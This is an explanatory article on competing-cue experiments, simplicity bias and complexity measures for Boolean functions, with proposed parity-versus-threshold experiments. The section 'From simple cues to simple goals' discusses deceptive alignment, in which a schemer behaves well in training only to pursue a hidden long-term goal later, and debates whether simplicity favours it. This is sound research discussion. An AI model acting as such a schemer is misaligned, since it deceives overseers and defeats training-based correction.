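# Competing-cue experiments and the complexity measures that predict which cue a network adopts

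## What a competing-cue experiment is

A competing-cue experiment tests which cues a neural network uses to classify inputs such as images or sentences. Cues are features of the input that predict the label, and often more than one would be enough. Most photographs of ducks, for example, show water behind the bird, so a network can label them correctly from either the duck or the water. Its score on ordinary test photographs will be much the same either way. To find out which cue the network uses, the experimenter trains it on data in which two or more cues predict the correct label, then tests it on examples where those cues point to different labels.

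Researchers have run such experiments on images, strings of bits, language, game-playing agents and the reward models that help train chatbots. The usual explanation for the results is a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to produce simple functions. But "simple" has several meanings, and the simplest cue under one meaning is not always the simplest under another.

### Three colours and three shapes

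Suppose a training set contains only red circles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2, and blue triangles labelled 3. A network that reads only colour and a network that reads only shape would both fit this set perfectly, and adding more images of the same kind would not distinguish them. A training set is ambiguous in this way when the cues give the same answer on every example or, in looser versions, on nearly every one. If the trained network is then shown a red triangle, an answer of 1 follows colour, an answer of 3 follows shape, and an answer of 2, which also happens, follows neither. A conflict test is made up of examples like this, where the cues give different answers.

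In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general procedure, which they named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly a person can switch between sorting rules. They arrange all combinations of cue values in a grid with one axis per cue. The ambiguous examples lie along the diagonal, so they call these examples the "diagonal" training set. Every cue has the same number of values, and features outside the comparison vary at random. The same grid of images supports several tasks because every image can be labelled by colour or by shape, and the two labellings coincide only on the diagonal.

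To measure which cue a network has adopted, they compute one accuracy per cue. Let there be *K* cues with *L* values each, let *f* be the network, and let the image *X* with indices *i*₁ to *i*_K be one whose first cue has value *i*₁, and so on. The accuracy for cue *k* is

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big(f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big)$$

In words: visit every cell of the grid, check how often the network's output equals the label that cue *k* alone would give, and take the average. With three colours and three shapes there are nine cells. A network that uses only colour produces these outputs:

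| | Circle (shape label 1) | Square (shape label 2) | Triangle (shape label 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (colour label 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (colour label 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (colour label 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All nine outputs are correct by the colour labels, so the score is 100%. Only the outputs in the three diagonal cells, where the row and column numbers are equal, are also correct by the shape labels, which gives a score of 3/9, or 33%. Scimeca and colleagues state the general result that a network with perfect accuracy on one cue must score exactly 1/*L* on each of the others.

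The 33% comes entirely from the cells where the two labellings agree. On the six conflict cells this network's shape accuracy is zero, so the 33% does not indicate any knowledge of shape. The per-cue accuracies also have to be read together. A network that follows colour in three of the conflict cells and shape in the other three scores 67% on both cues, while one that gives the third, unrelated label in every conflict cell scores 33% on both.

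The training data cannot determine which cue the network adopts. Any weights that solve either the colour task or the shape task on the whole grid also solve the diagonal training set, but no weights solve both tasks. The choice of cue must therefore depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure, or how colour and shape appear in pixels.

A conflict test can compare only the cues the experimenter thought of. Scimeca and colleagues ran into this limit when they moved from drawn shapes to photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as the cues. The networks reached 100% on the diagonal, but none of the three cues could account for it, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using another cue that nobody had labelled.

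### Using a cue and representing it

A network whose answers follow colour may still carry information about shape. For example, some of its internal units might respond to corners without affecting the output. Reliance is the degree to which the output depends on a cue, while representation is whether the network contains information about the cue at all. Measuring them requires different tools.

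To test whether a network relies on a cue, an experimenter changes the input and observes the output. Conflict accuracy does this with new combinations of cues. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes two related tests for a case where one cue is the intended one. In the first, the experimenter alters or removes the intended cue. If accuracy barely falls, the network must have been using something else, but the test does not identify what. In the second, the experimenter alters a suspected cue, and a large fall in accuracy shows that the network relied on it. The book's example is a skateboard detector trained on photographs in which a person nearly always stands on the board. The experimenter paints the person out and checks whether the score for "skateboard" drops.

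Such edits must change one cue without changing the rest of the image, which is harder with photographs than with drawn shapes. To change an object's texture, for instance, one can paste a new surface inside its outline or use style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface qualities of another. According to the textbook, style transfer is less abrupt. With synthetic or tabular data, it is easier to shuffle a cue, for example by giving each test example the colour of another picked at random, and measure how much accuracy falls. All these methods produce inputs unlike anything in training, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the strangeness of the input.

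The standard tool for measuring representation is a probe. The experimenter freezes the network, records its internal activations on many images, and trains a small classifier to predict the shape from them. The probe's accuracy measures the shape's decodability. The probe needs data from the whole grid, because on diagonal data it could get every shape right by using colour alone. Even perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the shape information.

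The distinction also matters outside image classification. *Appendices to "Without specific countermeasures"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, proposes a test for theories about what AI systems learn to pursue. An experimenter would first show that a pre-trained model can recognise red, then describe a reward scheme that ought to favour approaching red objects and predict in advance that the model will approach purple ones instead. If the prediction came true, red would be a cue that the model represents but does not use.

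### When one cue is right more often

In the grid design all cues have equal predictivity, meaning that each gives the right label equally often in training (here, always). Many other experiments, and most real datasets, combine an easy cue that is sometimes wrong with a harder one that is always right. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a network that must classify celebrity portraits by gender. Half the portraits show blonde women, 40% dark-haired men, 7% dark-haired women and 3% blonde men. The rule "blonde means female" is right for 90% of the set but wrong for every blonde man and dark-haired woman. Hair colour is a proxy here, a cue that agrees with the intended one over most or all of the training data and disagrees with it elsewhere.

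The remaining 10% are disambiguating examples, on which the label agrees with one cue and not the other. If a network trained on these portraits still relies on hair colour, the easy cue has won even though relying on it lowers training accuracy (unless the network has memorised the exceptions). If the network relies on the face, the result does not show whether the face won because it was more predictive or because it was easier to learn than the experimenter supposed. Experiments with equally predictive cues test which one a network adopts when both predict the label equally well, while experiments with unequal cues test how much less predictive an easy cue can be and still win. A cue may do well in the first kind of experiment and lose badly in the second, so the two sets of results cannot simply be combined.

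### From simple cues to simple goals

Proxies can be goals as well as visual features. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand edge of the level may learn to run right, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin. Training is ambiguous between these goals, just as a training set can be ambiguous between colour and shape. *The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that rival hypotheses about an advanced AI system's motivations all propose motivations that would produce high-scoring behaviour in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

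Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, explicitly extends the argument from cues to goals. His talk starts with a competing-cue experiment in which a network learns from blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, then sorts by colour when the colours swap. He attributes this to the colour rule being simpler and easier for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error, to find. He then imagines two systems that both understand perfectly what their trainers want. One shares the trainers' objective, while the other has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later, which he calls deceptive alignment (other writers call such a system a schemer). Both systems behave the same way in training, so something other than the training data must determine which one training produces.

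In one version of the argument, simplicity decides between the aligned system and the deceptive one. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the network's weights. He divides each system into a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. The first two must be about equally good in both systems, so the comparison depends on the objective. The aligned system has to specify everything the trainers want, or at least a reliable pointer to it. The deceptive system can use whatever long-term goal is shortest to state, such as gold coins, and work out the rest by reasoning. The more complicated the trainers' objective, the larger the deceptive system's advantage. Hubinger concedes that the deceptive system needs more computation each time it acts, but he expects developers to move away from training that favours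 fast algorithms, because he thinks such algorithms generalise worse.

The colour experiment supports this argument only if the network adopted colour rather than shape *because* the colour rule has the shorter code. If it adopted colour because a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to detect it, the result has no obvious bearing on gold coins.

Carlsmith makes a similar complaint in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. He separates Hubinger's code length, which depends on the choice of programming language, from the number of parameters the network itself uses for the algorithm. He also warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable to begin with", since that makes a preference for simple hypotheses true by definition. He then applies the distinction between representing a concept and using it to goals. A deceptive system also has to represent honesty, reward and the trainers' wishes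 in order to behave as they want, so the relevant measure is the extra complexity of making a concept it already has steer its behaviour. For a rough estimate, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts. An efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to point at one of them, so at one parameter per bit the simplest deceptive goal needs about 50 fewer parameters, in a model with a trillion. He offers this as an intuition pump and expects the details to be tricky, but it suggests that the advantage could be real and still far too small to matter.

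Belrose and Pope (2024) give a more hostile reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, they argue, then it just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals sound simple are not evidence. If it means the biases that trained networks actually show, the evidence in their view counts against scheming. Networks lean towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes little as the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it has escaped supervision. They also offer a parody in which training should prefer overfitting, because an overfitted network can compute a constant outside its training set and constants are simple. Training does not in fact prefer overfitting.

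The parody is the weaker part, because a function that fits all the training data and then turns constant has to encode where the switch happens, which is not obviously simple. The point about low-frequency functions is better, though Belrose and Pope only sketch it. It also depends on what counts as a small change of input, since a few altered words may make a large difference to a network's internal activations. Still, it shows that the two sides measure complexity differently. Hubinger uses description length and finds the deceptive system simpler, while Belrose and Pope, when they turn to observed biases, use something close to sensitivity (how readily the output changes when the input does) and find it more complex. Which side has the better case depends partly on which measure predicts what training produces, and cues are much easier to experiment on than long-term goals.

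### A ranking without a reason

A competing-cue experiment ranks cues for a given learner and a given dataset. The ranking can be quite stable. Scimeca and colleagues trained three architectures from ten random starting points each, and on the drawn shapes colour ranked first every time they compared the averages. But that ranking is specific to those images, and paler colours or larger shapes might have changed it.

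The ranking alone does not explain why networks prefer colour to shape. A few pixels are enough to read colour, a smaller network can compute it, and a network may well learn it sooner, so a theory based on any one of these differences predicts that colour wins. Scimeca and colleagues favour Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a thing. *Physics of RL*, a post on how motivations emerge in reinforcement learning, raises the possibility that training favours some motivations because they improve reward faster, which need not involve simplicity. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it uses cues that they rank differently, such as a cue that has a short program but that networks learn slowly.

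## The complexity measures and the cue pairs that separate them

Parity, which is 1 when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, is such a cue. A one-line program computes it, yet networks learn it slowly. Functions of bits make good test cues because most complexity measures have exact values for them, whereas no one can calculate those values for a cue like the shape of an object in an image. Such functions may even be necessary to separate the measures. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of a simple feature from earlier work and expects them to be highly correlated in practice, except on carefully constructed functions.

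### Linearity, sensitivity and Fourier degree

A function of *n* bits is linearly separable if a weighted sum of the bits, compared with a cut-off, gives the right value on every input. With each bit written as −1 or +1, such a function has the form

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(a_0+a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n)$$

and is known as a threshold function. The smallest failures have two bits. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) counts 14 threshold functions among the 16 functions of two bits. The exceptions are exclusive-or (XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1) and its complement.

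A yes-or-no test cannot rank two nonlinear cues. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures a cue's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that cue. The paper's main building block is the *k*-slab, a coordinate along which the two classes alternate across *k* separate regions. A *k*-slab needs *k* − 1 pieces, so a 5-slab needs four. The count depends on where the data lie as well as on the rule, because a boundary can pass anywhere through a gap that contains no data.

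Average sensitivity requires neither a network nor a training set. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, define it as

$$s(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

where the last term is *x* with bit *i* flipped. In words: take each input in turn, count the single-bit flips that change the output, and average the counts. The result lies between 0 and *n*. A function that depends on only *k* of its bits has a sensitivity of at most *k*, and the parity of those *k* bits reaches that maximum. (Bhattamishra and colleagues usually divide by *n*. The figures below are undivided.)

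Fourier degree comes from writing a function with values −1 and +1 as a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

Here *S* runs over all sets of bits, and the product is the parity of the bits in *S*. The degree is the size of the largest set with nonzero weight. The majority of three bits is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃), which has degree 3. The squared weights add up to 1, and the average set size, weighted by these squares, equals the average sensitivity. For the majority of three, that gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. Because the degree is the maximum set size rather than the average, it can be much larger than the average sensitivity when a function has a little weight on one very large set.

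### Description length and its stand-ins

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. It can change by up to a fixed amount with the programming language, so a gap of a few bits between two cues doesn't show which is simpler. No algorithm can compute it for every function, but counting programs gives a lower limit for most functions in a family. Fewer than 2^*k* programs are shorter than *k* bits, so nearly all members of a family of 2^*m* functions need about *m* bits or more in any language.

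Researchers often settle for complexity measures they can compute. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried three besides sensitivity: the size of the smallest sum-of-products expression (an OR of ANDs) for the function, the entropy of its labels over all inputs, and the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs for which flipping a single bit can change the output. In randomly initialised networks with 7-bit inputs, all three correlated with sensitivity.

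Entropy, critical sample ratio and expression size are poor substitutes for program length on the functions that matter here. Entropy is the same for every function that outputs 1 on half its inputs, including a single bit, majority and parity. The critical sample ratio is 1 for parity and also for a single bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output, but it is only 0.39 for the majority of 15 bits. The sum-of-products expression for the parity of 15 bits needs 16,384 terms, against 6,435 for majority, although both have one-line programs. A finding that networks prefer small expressions may therefore be evidence about sensitivity, but it is only weak evidence about program length.

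A different approach counts the bits needed to transmit the training labels. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), the cost of a model *p* is

$$L(p)+\sum_{(x,y)}-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels once the model is known. If two cues both give the right label on every training example, the second term is the same for both, so the comparison depends only on *L*, whatever the size of the dataset. Marty and colleagues let *L* depend on the learner, because a learning algorithm may contain prior knowledge that shortens the description of some functions. They estimate it by prequential coding, which encodes each label using the learner's prediction from the earlier examples and adds up the code lengths. Their *L* therefore depends on the network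 as well as the function, unlike program length, which depends only on the function (up to the choice of language).

### Decodability

Decodability depends most on the network. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measures it by training a linear probe on one layer of an untrained network. The score is specific to the cue, how the cue is rendered in the input, the architecture, the layer and the probe. On pictures of large letters made of small ones, the probe could decode both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, but with only about 25% accuracy from ResNet-50, a deeper one. Chance was 4.3%.

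The probe is linear by choice. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists use only linear readouts to model what the next stage of processing could use, but notes that a nonlinear stage could use more. It also mentions the alternative of allowing a complex probe and measuring its description length.

Using an untrained network also matters, because a low complexity score measured after training could be a result of the network's reliance on a feature and not the cause. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found that the features that contributed most to a network's output became simpler during training, and that the network extracted them at earlier layers.

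### Five functions of 15 bits

The table compares five functions on the measures that don't need a network. The last column gives the number of bits needed to pick one function out of its family, excluding the short fixed program that each family needs.

| Function | Linear? | Average sensitivity | Fourier degree | Bits to specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the bits | yes | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Majority | yes | 3.1 | 15 | 0 |
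| Parity of all 15 | no | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Random lookup table on four of the bits | rarely | 2 on average | 4 in most cases | 26.4 |
| Threshold function with arbitrary weights | yes | at most 3.1 | usually high, at most 15 | over 100 in the typical case |

The 3.9 bits in the first row is log₂ 15, the information needed to identify one of the 15 input bits. For majority, flipping a bit changes the output only when the other 14 are split seven to seven. This happens with probability 3,432/16,384, or 0.209, so the average sensitivity is 15 times that, or 3.14. Majority has degree 15, like parity, but its sensitivity is much lower because two-thirds of its squared weight is on single bits.

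A random lookup table on four bits has 16 entries, which take one bit each to describe. Specifying which four of the 15 input bits the table reads takes another log₂ 1,365 = 10.4 bits. Flipping any one of those four selects another random entry and changes the output half the time, so the sensitivity is 4 × ½ = 2 on average. Fewer than 6% of such tables are linearly separable.

*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) cites an older result that, for *n* ≥ 6, there are at least 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 8) threshold functions on *n* bits, which for 15 bits is 2^113. A classical upper bound, also in Xie, is about 2^186 for 15 bits. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 8,000 of these 15-bit functions has a program shorter than 100 bits. The programs are long because the weights need precision. According to *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements,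 and random tensors* (2018), a threshold function stores roughly *n* bits per coefficient.

That precision does not make the function sensitive. Flipping the bits with negative weights leaves sensitivity unchanged, so we can assume all weights are positive. Sensitivity then equals the average product of *f*(*x*) and the sum of the bits. Majority maximizes this average because it always takes the sign of the sum, which gives the limit of 3.1.

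Parity has a tiny program, but it is not linear and has the highest possible sensitivity. An arbitrary threshold function is linear and not very sensitive, but it takes over 100 bits to describe. Description length therefore predicts that a network trained on both will adopt parity, while linearity and sensitivity predict that it will adopt the threshold function.

Such a pair is consistent with Bhattamishra and colleagues' remark that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, because "low" there is relative to all functions. An arbitrary function of 15 bits takes 2^15 = 32,768 bits to write down, so 186 bits is very low by comparison. The two measures can correlate broadly across random functions and still rank the few simple functions that would serve as cues in opposite orders.

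### Pairs that separate the other measures

Linearity and sensitivity rank parity and the threshold function in the same order, so separating the two measures requires another pair, such as XOR of two bits and majority. XOR is not linearly separable but has a sensitivity of only 2. Majority is linearly separable, and its sensitivity exceeds 2 once it covers seven bits or more (2.19 at seven, 3.14 at fifteen). Description length barely distinguishes this pair, because specifying which two of 15 bits XOR uses takes only 6.7 bits, and a change of description language could easily cancel that difference.

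Changing the network while keeping the cues fixed can separate decodability from both of these measures. Suppose the cues are the parity of one 15-bit block and the majority of another, and the network has a frozen first layer that replaces each block with its running parities: the first bit, the parity of the first two, the parity of the first three, and so on. This layer is invertible, so it loses no information. A probe on the layer can decode parity perfectly from a single unit, but it does much worse on majority, which no single unit matches on more than 60.5% of inputs. The cues are still the same functions of the original bits, so majority remains linear and far less sensitive than parity. Adding the frozen layer therefore reverses the prediction from decodability and leaves the predictions from the other two measures unchanged.

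The frozen layer can fairly be counted as part of the input, in which case parity becomes linear and insensitive. Both measures therefore depend on a choice of coordinates, which is a weakness because nobody can say which layer's coordinates are right in a deep network. A code length that depends on the learner, like that of Marty and colleagues, would presumably change along with decodability.

### One pair as a full experiment

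Parity of 15 bits may be too hard for a network to learn, which would leave its preference untested. The experiment can instead use parity of four of the 15 input bits, which keeps the contrast with the threshold function. Its sensitivity is 4, above the maximum of 3.1 for any threshold function of 15 bits, and specifying which four inputs it uses takes only 10.4 bits of information.

1. For each run, choose four positions at random in the first block of 15 bits. Their parity is one cue. Draw 15 random weights for the second block and take the sign of the weighted sum as the other cue.
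2. Draw 30-bit strings uniformly and keep only those on which the cues agree. The label is their common value.
3. Train the network until it fits the training set.
4. Test it on new strings where the cues agree, then on strings where they disagree.

The threshold function here has no constant term, so flipping every input bit flips its output, and it gives each label half the time. Parity also gives each label half the time, so step 2 discards half the strings and leaves the labels balanced. Without the constant term, the function takes somewhat fewer bits to specify. Fixing one input bit turns it into an ordinary threshold function of the other 14, and the same bounds give between 99 and 161 bits to specify a typical member of the family. Random weights do not pick all members equally often, so this range is only a guide for any one run.

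Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use nearly the same procedure in *Complexity Matters*. They draw each string from the agreeing set with probability λ and from the disagreeing set otherwise. The experiment above is the case λ = 1.

For the three pairs, the measures give these predictions about which cue the network will follow on the conflict test:

| Pair | Linearity | Sensitivity | Fourier degree | Description length | Decodability |
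|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of four bits, or arbitrary threshold function | threshold | threshold | parity, usually | parity | threshold (to be confirmed by a probe) |
| XOR of two bits, or majority | majority | XOR | XOR | too close to call | majority (to be confirmed by a probe) |
| Parity or majority, behind running parities | majority | majority | tie | too close to call | parity |

No single cue pair would separate all the measures. If the network adopts the threshold function in the first row, that is evidence against description length, but it supports linearity, sensitivity, decodability and any theory based on learning speed equally. The second row is then needed to separate linearity from sensitivity.

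A score of 50% on the conflict test is hard to interpret because the output is binary. A network that memorised the training set would score about 50%, but it would also fail on new strings where the cues agree, which is why the agreement test comes first. A network might also have learned to answer 1 only when both cues indicate 1. This rule fits all the training data but gives 0 on every conflict string, which also scores 50%. Splitting the conflict strings by which cue indicates 1 reveals the rule, because a network that follows one cue reverses its answer between the two halves, while this network still answers 0.

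### Controls

Both cues must have equal predictivity, which step 2 guarantees. They should also have equal signal strength, meaning the same values of −1 and +1, blocks of the same length, and no favoured place in the string. Place matters because *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that position biases what networks represent. Shuffling the 30 positions again in each run removes the problem. One inequality remains, because parity uses four bits of its block and the threshold function uses all 15. Using a four-bit threshold function instead would not help, because it takes fewer than 12 bits to specify, which would remove the difference in description length.

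The network must be able to learn each cue on its own. To check this, the experimenter trains it on the same number of strings with one cue predicting the label and the other block random. Paren's results show that this check could easily fail. With 8,000 examples, both a transformer and a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers) reliably learned parities of eight bits in a 16-bit string. But when Paren gave the transformer fresh examples at every step, it failed on strings longer than ten bits within the same number of steps. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one element at a time, generally fail to learn sparse parities on strings of more than 20 bits. An LSTM that follows the threshold function in a 30-bit experiment therefore probably does so because it can't learn parity,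 rather than because of a preference between the cues.

Experiments need several architectures because the bias may be specific to one of them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, and obtained networks that learned more complex functions. Ideally, the architectures would differ in one respect at a time. Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron and used a different learning rate and regularisation, so Paren does not treat the comparison as a direct one.

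Experiments need many random seeds because networks often learn parity in some runs and not in others. Peters and colleagues trained 300 networks of each type for this reason, with varied starting weights and training settings. Qiu and colleagues repeated some experiments 30 times, and Paren averaged over at least five runs. Each run should also draw new positions and weights, or the result may depend on one unusual threshold function. Researchers should publish each run's score, since an average of 50% could come from networks that each follow one cue completely.

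Finally, the experimenter should write down the predictions before training, because with so many variants available, some measure will fit any result after the fact. In the first pair, parity is simpler by strict Fourier degree and the threshold function is simpler by average sensitivity, yet either measure could be described as "low-frequency bias". Program length and sum-of-products size also rank parity and majority differently.

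### All inputs or only the training inputs

The figures so far average over all possible strings, even though a network is trained on only a few thousand. A measure computed on the training inputs alone must give both cues the same score when the training set is ambiguous, because the two cues have the same value on every training example.

Sensitivity measured only on the training strings is zero for both the parity and the threshold function, so it cannot separate them. The two cues occupy separate blocks and agree on every training string. Flipping one bit of a training string can change at most one cue. If it changes one, the cues disagree and the new string is not in the training set. Two training strings that differ in a single bit therefore always have the same label.

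The training set affects how precisely a network must learn a cue. A threshold rule has to be right only on the strings that occur, which allows coarser weights. A bound in Xie's paper on the regions formed by intersecting planes implies that 1,000 training strings can distinguish at most about 2^104 threshold rules on the second block, and 100 strings about 2^56. With less data, the description-length gap between the two cues shrinks but does not close, because parity takes only about ten bits to describe.

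To predict behaviour on conflict examples, a complexity measure has to cover inputs like them. Uniform random inputs suit bit strings, where the conflict examples are themselves uniform except that the cues disagree, but not images, because nearly all possible pixel arrays are noise. Teney and colleagues draw straight lines between pairs of training examples, add up how much the network's output changes along each line, and average the totals. The resulting score correlates closely with a Fourier-based one. For sentiment classifiers, Bhattamishra and colleagues replace one word of a real sentence at a time with random words and record how often the label changes. Both methods measure trained networks. Scoring a cue the same way would require an explicit function that computes the cue on these modified or in-between inputs, and nobody has such a function for shape.

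### Which pairs researchers have run

Colour and shape separate the measures poorly because colour is simpler on nearly all of them. In images of plain coloured objects, colour is close to linear in the pixels, insensitive to changes in a few of them, and computable by a short program. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour could be decoded most accurately from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, and that trained networks favoured the cues in the same order. That result fits decodability, but every other measure would also have predicted at least that colour comes first. The cues are also not matched in strength. Qiu and colleagues make a similar complaint about the standard image benchmarks, which were assembled ad hoc, making it hard to justify any claim about how complex their cues are.

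Experiments with constructed cues have mostly used pairs on which several measures agree:

| Source | Cues | Do the cues always agree in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | one linear coordinate against many 5-slabs or 7-slabs; a handwritten digit against a photographed vehicle | yes |
| Hermann and Lampinen | a linear cue in one 16-bit block against an XOR cue in another | no: the XOR cue is right 90% of the time, the linear cue 50% to 100% |
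| Qiu and colleagues | parity of 4 bits against parity of 10; a "staircase" function of degree 7 against one of degree 14 | no: 90% agreement in the main runs |
| Paren | parities in blocks of different length | no: predictivity differs |
| Peters and colleagues | a target function against a less sensitive rival on the same bits | no, but their error on the noisy training data is nearly equal |
| Marty and colleagues | colour, digit shape and a watermark | no: noise varies by cue |

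Some of these pairs separate sensitivity from program length, though their designers did not need them to. Parity of four bits and parity of ten have almost the same program, apart from the part that names the bits, but their sensitivities are 4 and 10, so a preference for the smaller one would be hard to explain by program length. Paren's parities lack this advantage because each covers half the bits of its block. Going from a 6-bit block to a 12-bit one raises the sensitivity from 3 to 6 and the information needed to name the bits from 4.3 to 9.9 bits. Qiu and colleagues also point out that the time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while the time needed to learn a staircase function (a sum in which each term extends the previous one by a bit) grows only polynomially. Pairing a parity with a staircase of equal degree would separate degree from learning speed,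 but they paired each type only with its own kind.

Peters and colleagues come closest to isolating a single measure. They chose a rival function almost as accurate as the target but much less sensitive, and their transformers learned functions close to the rival. But they did not match the two functions for program length or decodability. None of these experiments sets parity against an arbitrary threshold function, or XOR of two bits against majority, and none freezes a layer of running parities to reverse which cue is more decodable.

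## Linear against nonlinear cues

Shah and colleagues designed their data to test whether networks prefer linear cues. In their main experiment, one cue needs only a single straight cut to separate the classes, while the other 49 need four cuts each. Each of the 50 cues predicts the correct label on every example, but the networks used only the linear one.

### One linear coordinate among 49 slabs

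Each input is a point with 50 coordinates. On one coordinate, the first class ranges from 0.1 to 1 and the second from −1 to −0.1, so a cut at zero separates them. The other 49 are 5-slabs, on which the classes alternate across five regions. The gaps between regions are 0.2 wide, the same as the gap on the linear coordinate. The classes have the same mean on each slab coordinate because the slabs are symmetric about zero, and the same variance because the outermost regions hold few enough points, so neither statistic distinguishes them. A random rotation then mixes all the coordinates, so no input coordinate corresponds to a single cue.

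Another dataset contains no linear cue at all. It has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, which need six cuts each.

To measure reliance, the researchers randomise some of the cues in each test example and keep the original label. A randomised cue agrees with the label about half the time, so a network that relies completely on that cue falls to chance accuracy, rather than zero as it would on a conflict test.

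The table shows how well the outputs still ranked one class above the other after randomisation. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

| Training data | Networks | Simplest cue randomised | All other cues randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate, 49 5-slabs | fully connected, convolutional and recurrent, one or two layers | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | the same | 0.50 | 1.00 |
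| A digit joined to a vehicle | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Randomising the slabs left the distribution of the networks' raw outputs unchanged, so the networks were no less confident. Even with 249 slabs and 2,000 hidden units, the network used only the linear coordinate. The slabs were not too hard to learn, since networks trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples.

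The last row of the table comes from images that each join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. All four image classifiers ignored the vehicle, and two other choices of digits and vehicles gave the same result. However, the vehicle is a slightly less reliable cue. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on new images when it had only the vehicles to go by, whereas the digits allowed 100%.

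Shah and colleagues also made the linear cue less predictive. In 10% of examples they moved the linear coordinate into the gap around zero, where it carries no information, so the best possible accuracy from it was 95%. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks, each the best of 180 combinations of training settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and randomising the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to 50%. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they memorised most of the exceptions and never learned a slab. The networks therefore relied on the linear cue even though learning a slab would have raised test accuracy by about five points, but nobody varied the noise to find the level at which this preference would end.

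### Why a wide network ends up on the linear coordinate

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that a network with one hidden layer can end training with no dependence on the nonlinear cues. Their network averages the outputs of its units:

$$f(x)=\text{average of } a\,(w\cdot x+b)_+$$

Here (*z*)₊ is the ReLU activation function, which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights (*w*, *b*, *a*) of each unit form a vector of length 1, so putting more weight on one coordinate leaves less for the others.

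The proof assumes infinitely many units and starting weights that let the network learn new features (the "rich" regime). It uses a theorem of Chizat and Bach that training, if it converges, converges to the network with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest value of *y f*(*x*) over the data, where the label *y* is −1 or +1. The remaining step is to find the maximum-margin network for data with one linear coordinate.

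In those data, coordinate 1 is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other, with γ ≥ 1. No other coordinate is linearly separable: the negative class can take the value 0 on each of them, and the positive class can take both −1 and +1. Given the label, the coordinates are independent. The maximum-margin network is then

$$f(x)=\frac{(1+\gamma x_1)_+-(1-\gamma x_1)_+}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}$$

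No coordinate except the first appears in it, however many others there are.

A small example shows why the nonlinear coordinate gives a smaller margin. Suppose that *x*₁ is ±1 according to the label and that *x*₂ is 0 for the negative class and ±1 for the positive class. The formula gives a margin of √2/4, or about 0.35. A network that reads only *x*₂ needs some units that respond when *x*₂ is positive and others that respond when it is negative, because a ReLU unit is one-sided. It also needs units with a constant negative output, to bring the total below zero when *x*₂ is 0. The best division of the budget gives two-fifths to each of the first two groups and one-fifth to the constant units, and the margin is only 0.1.

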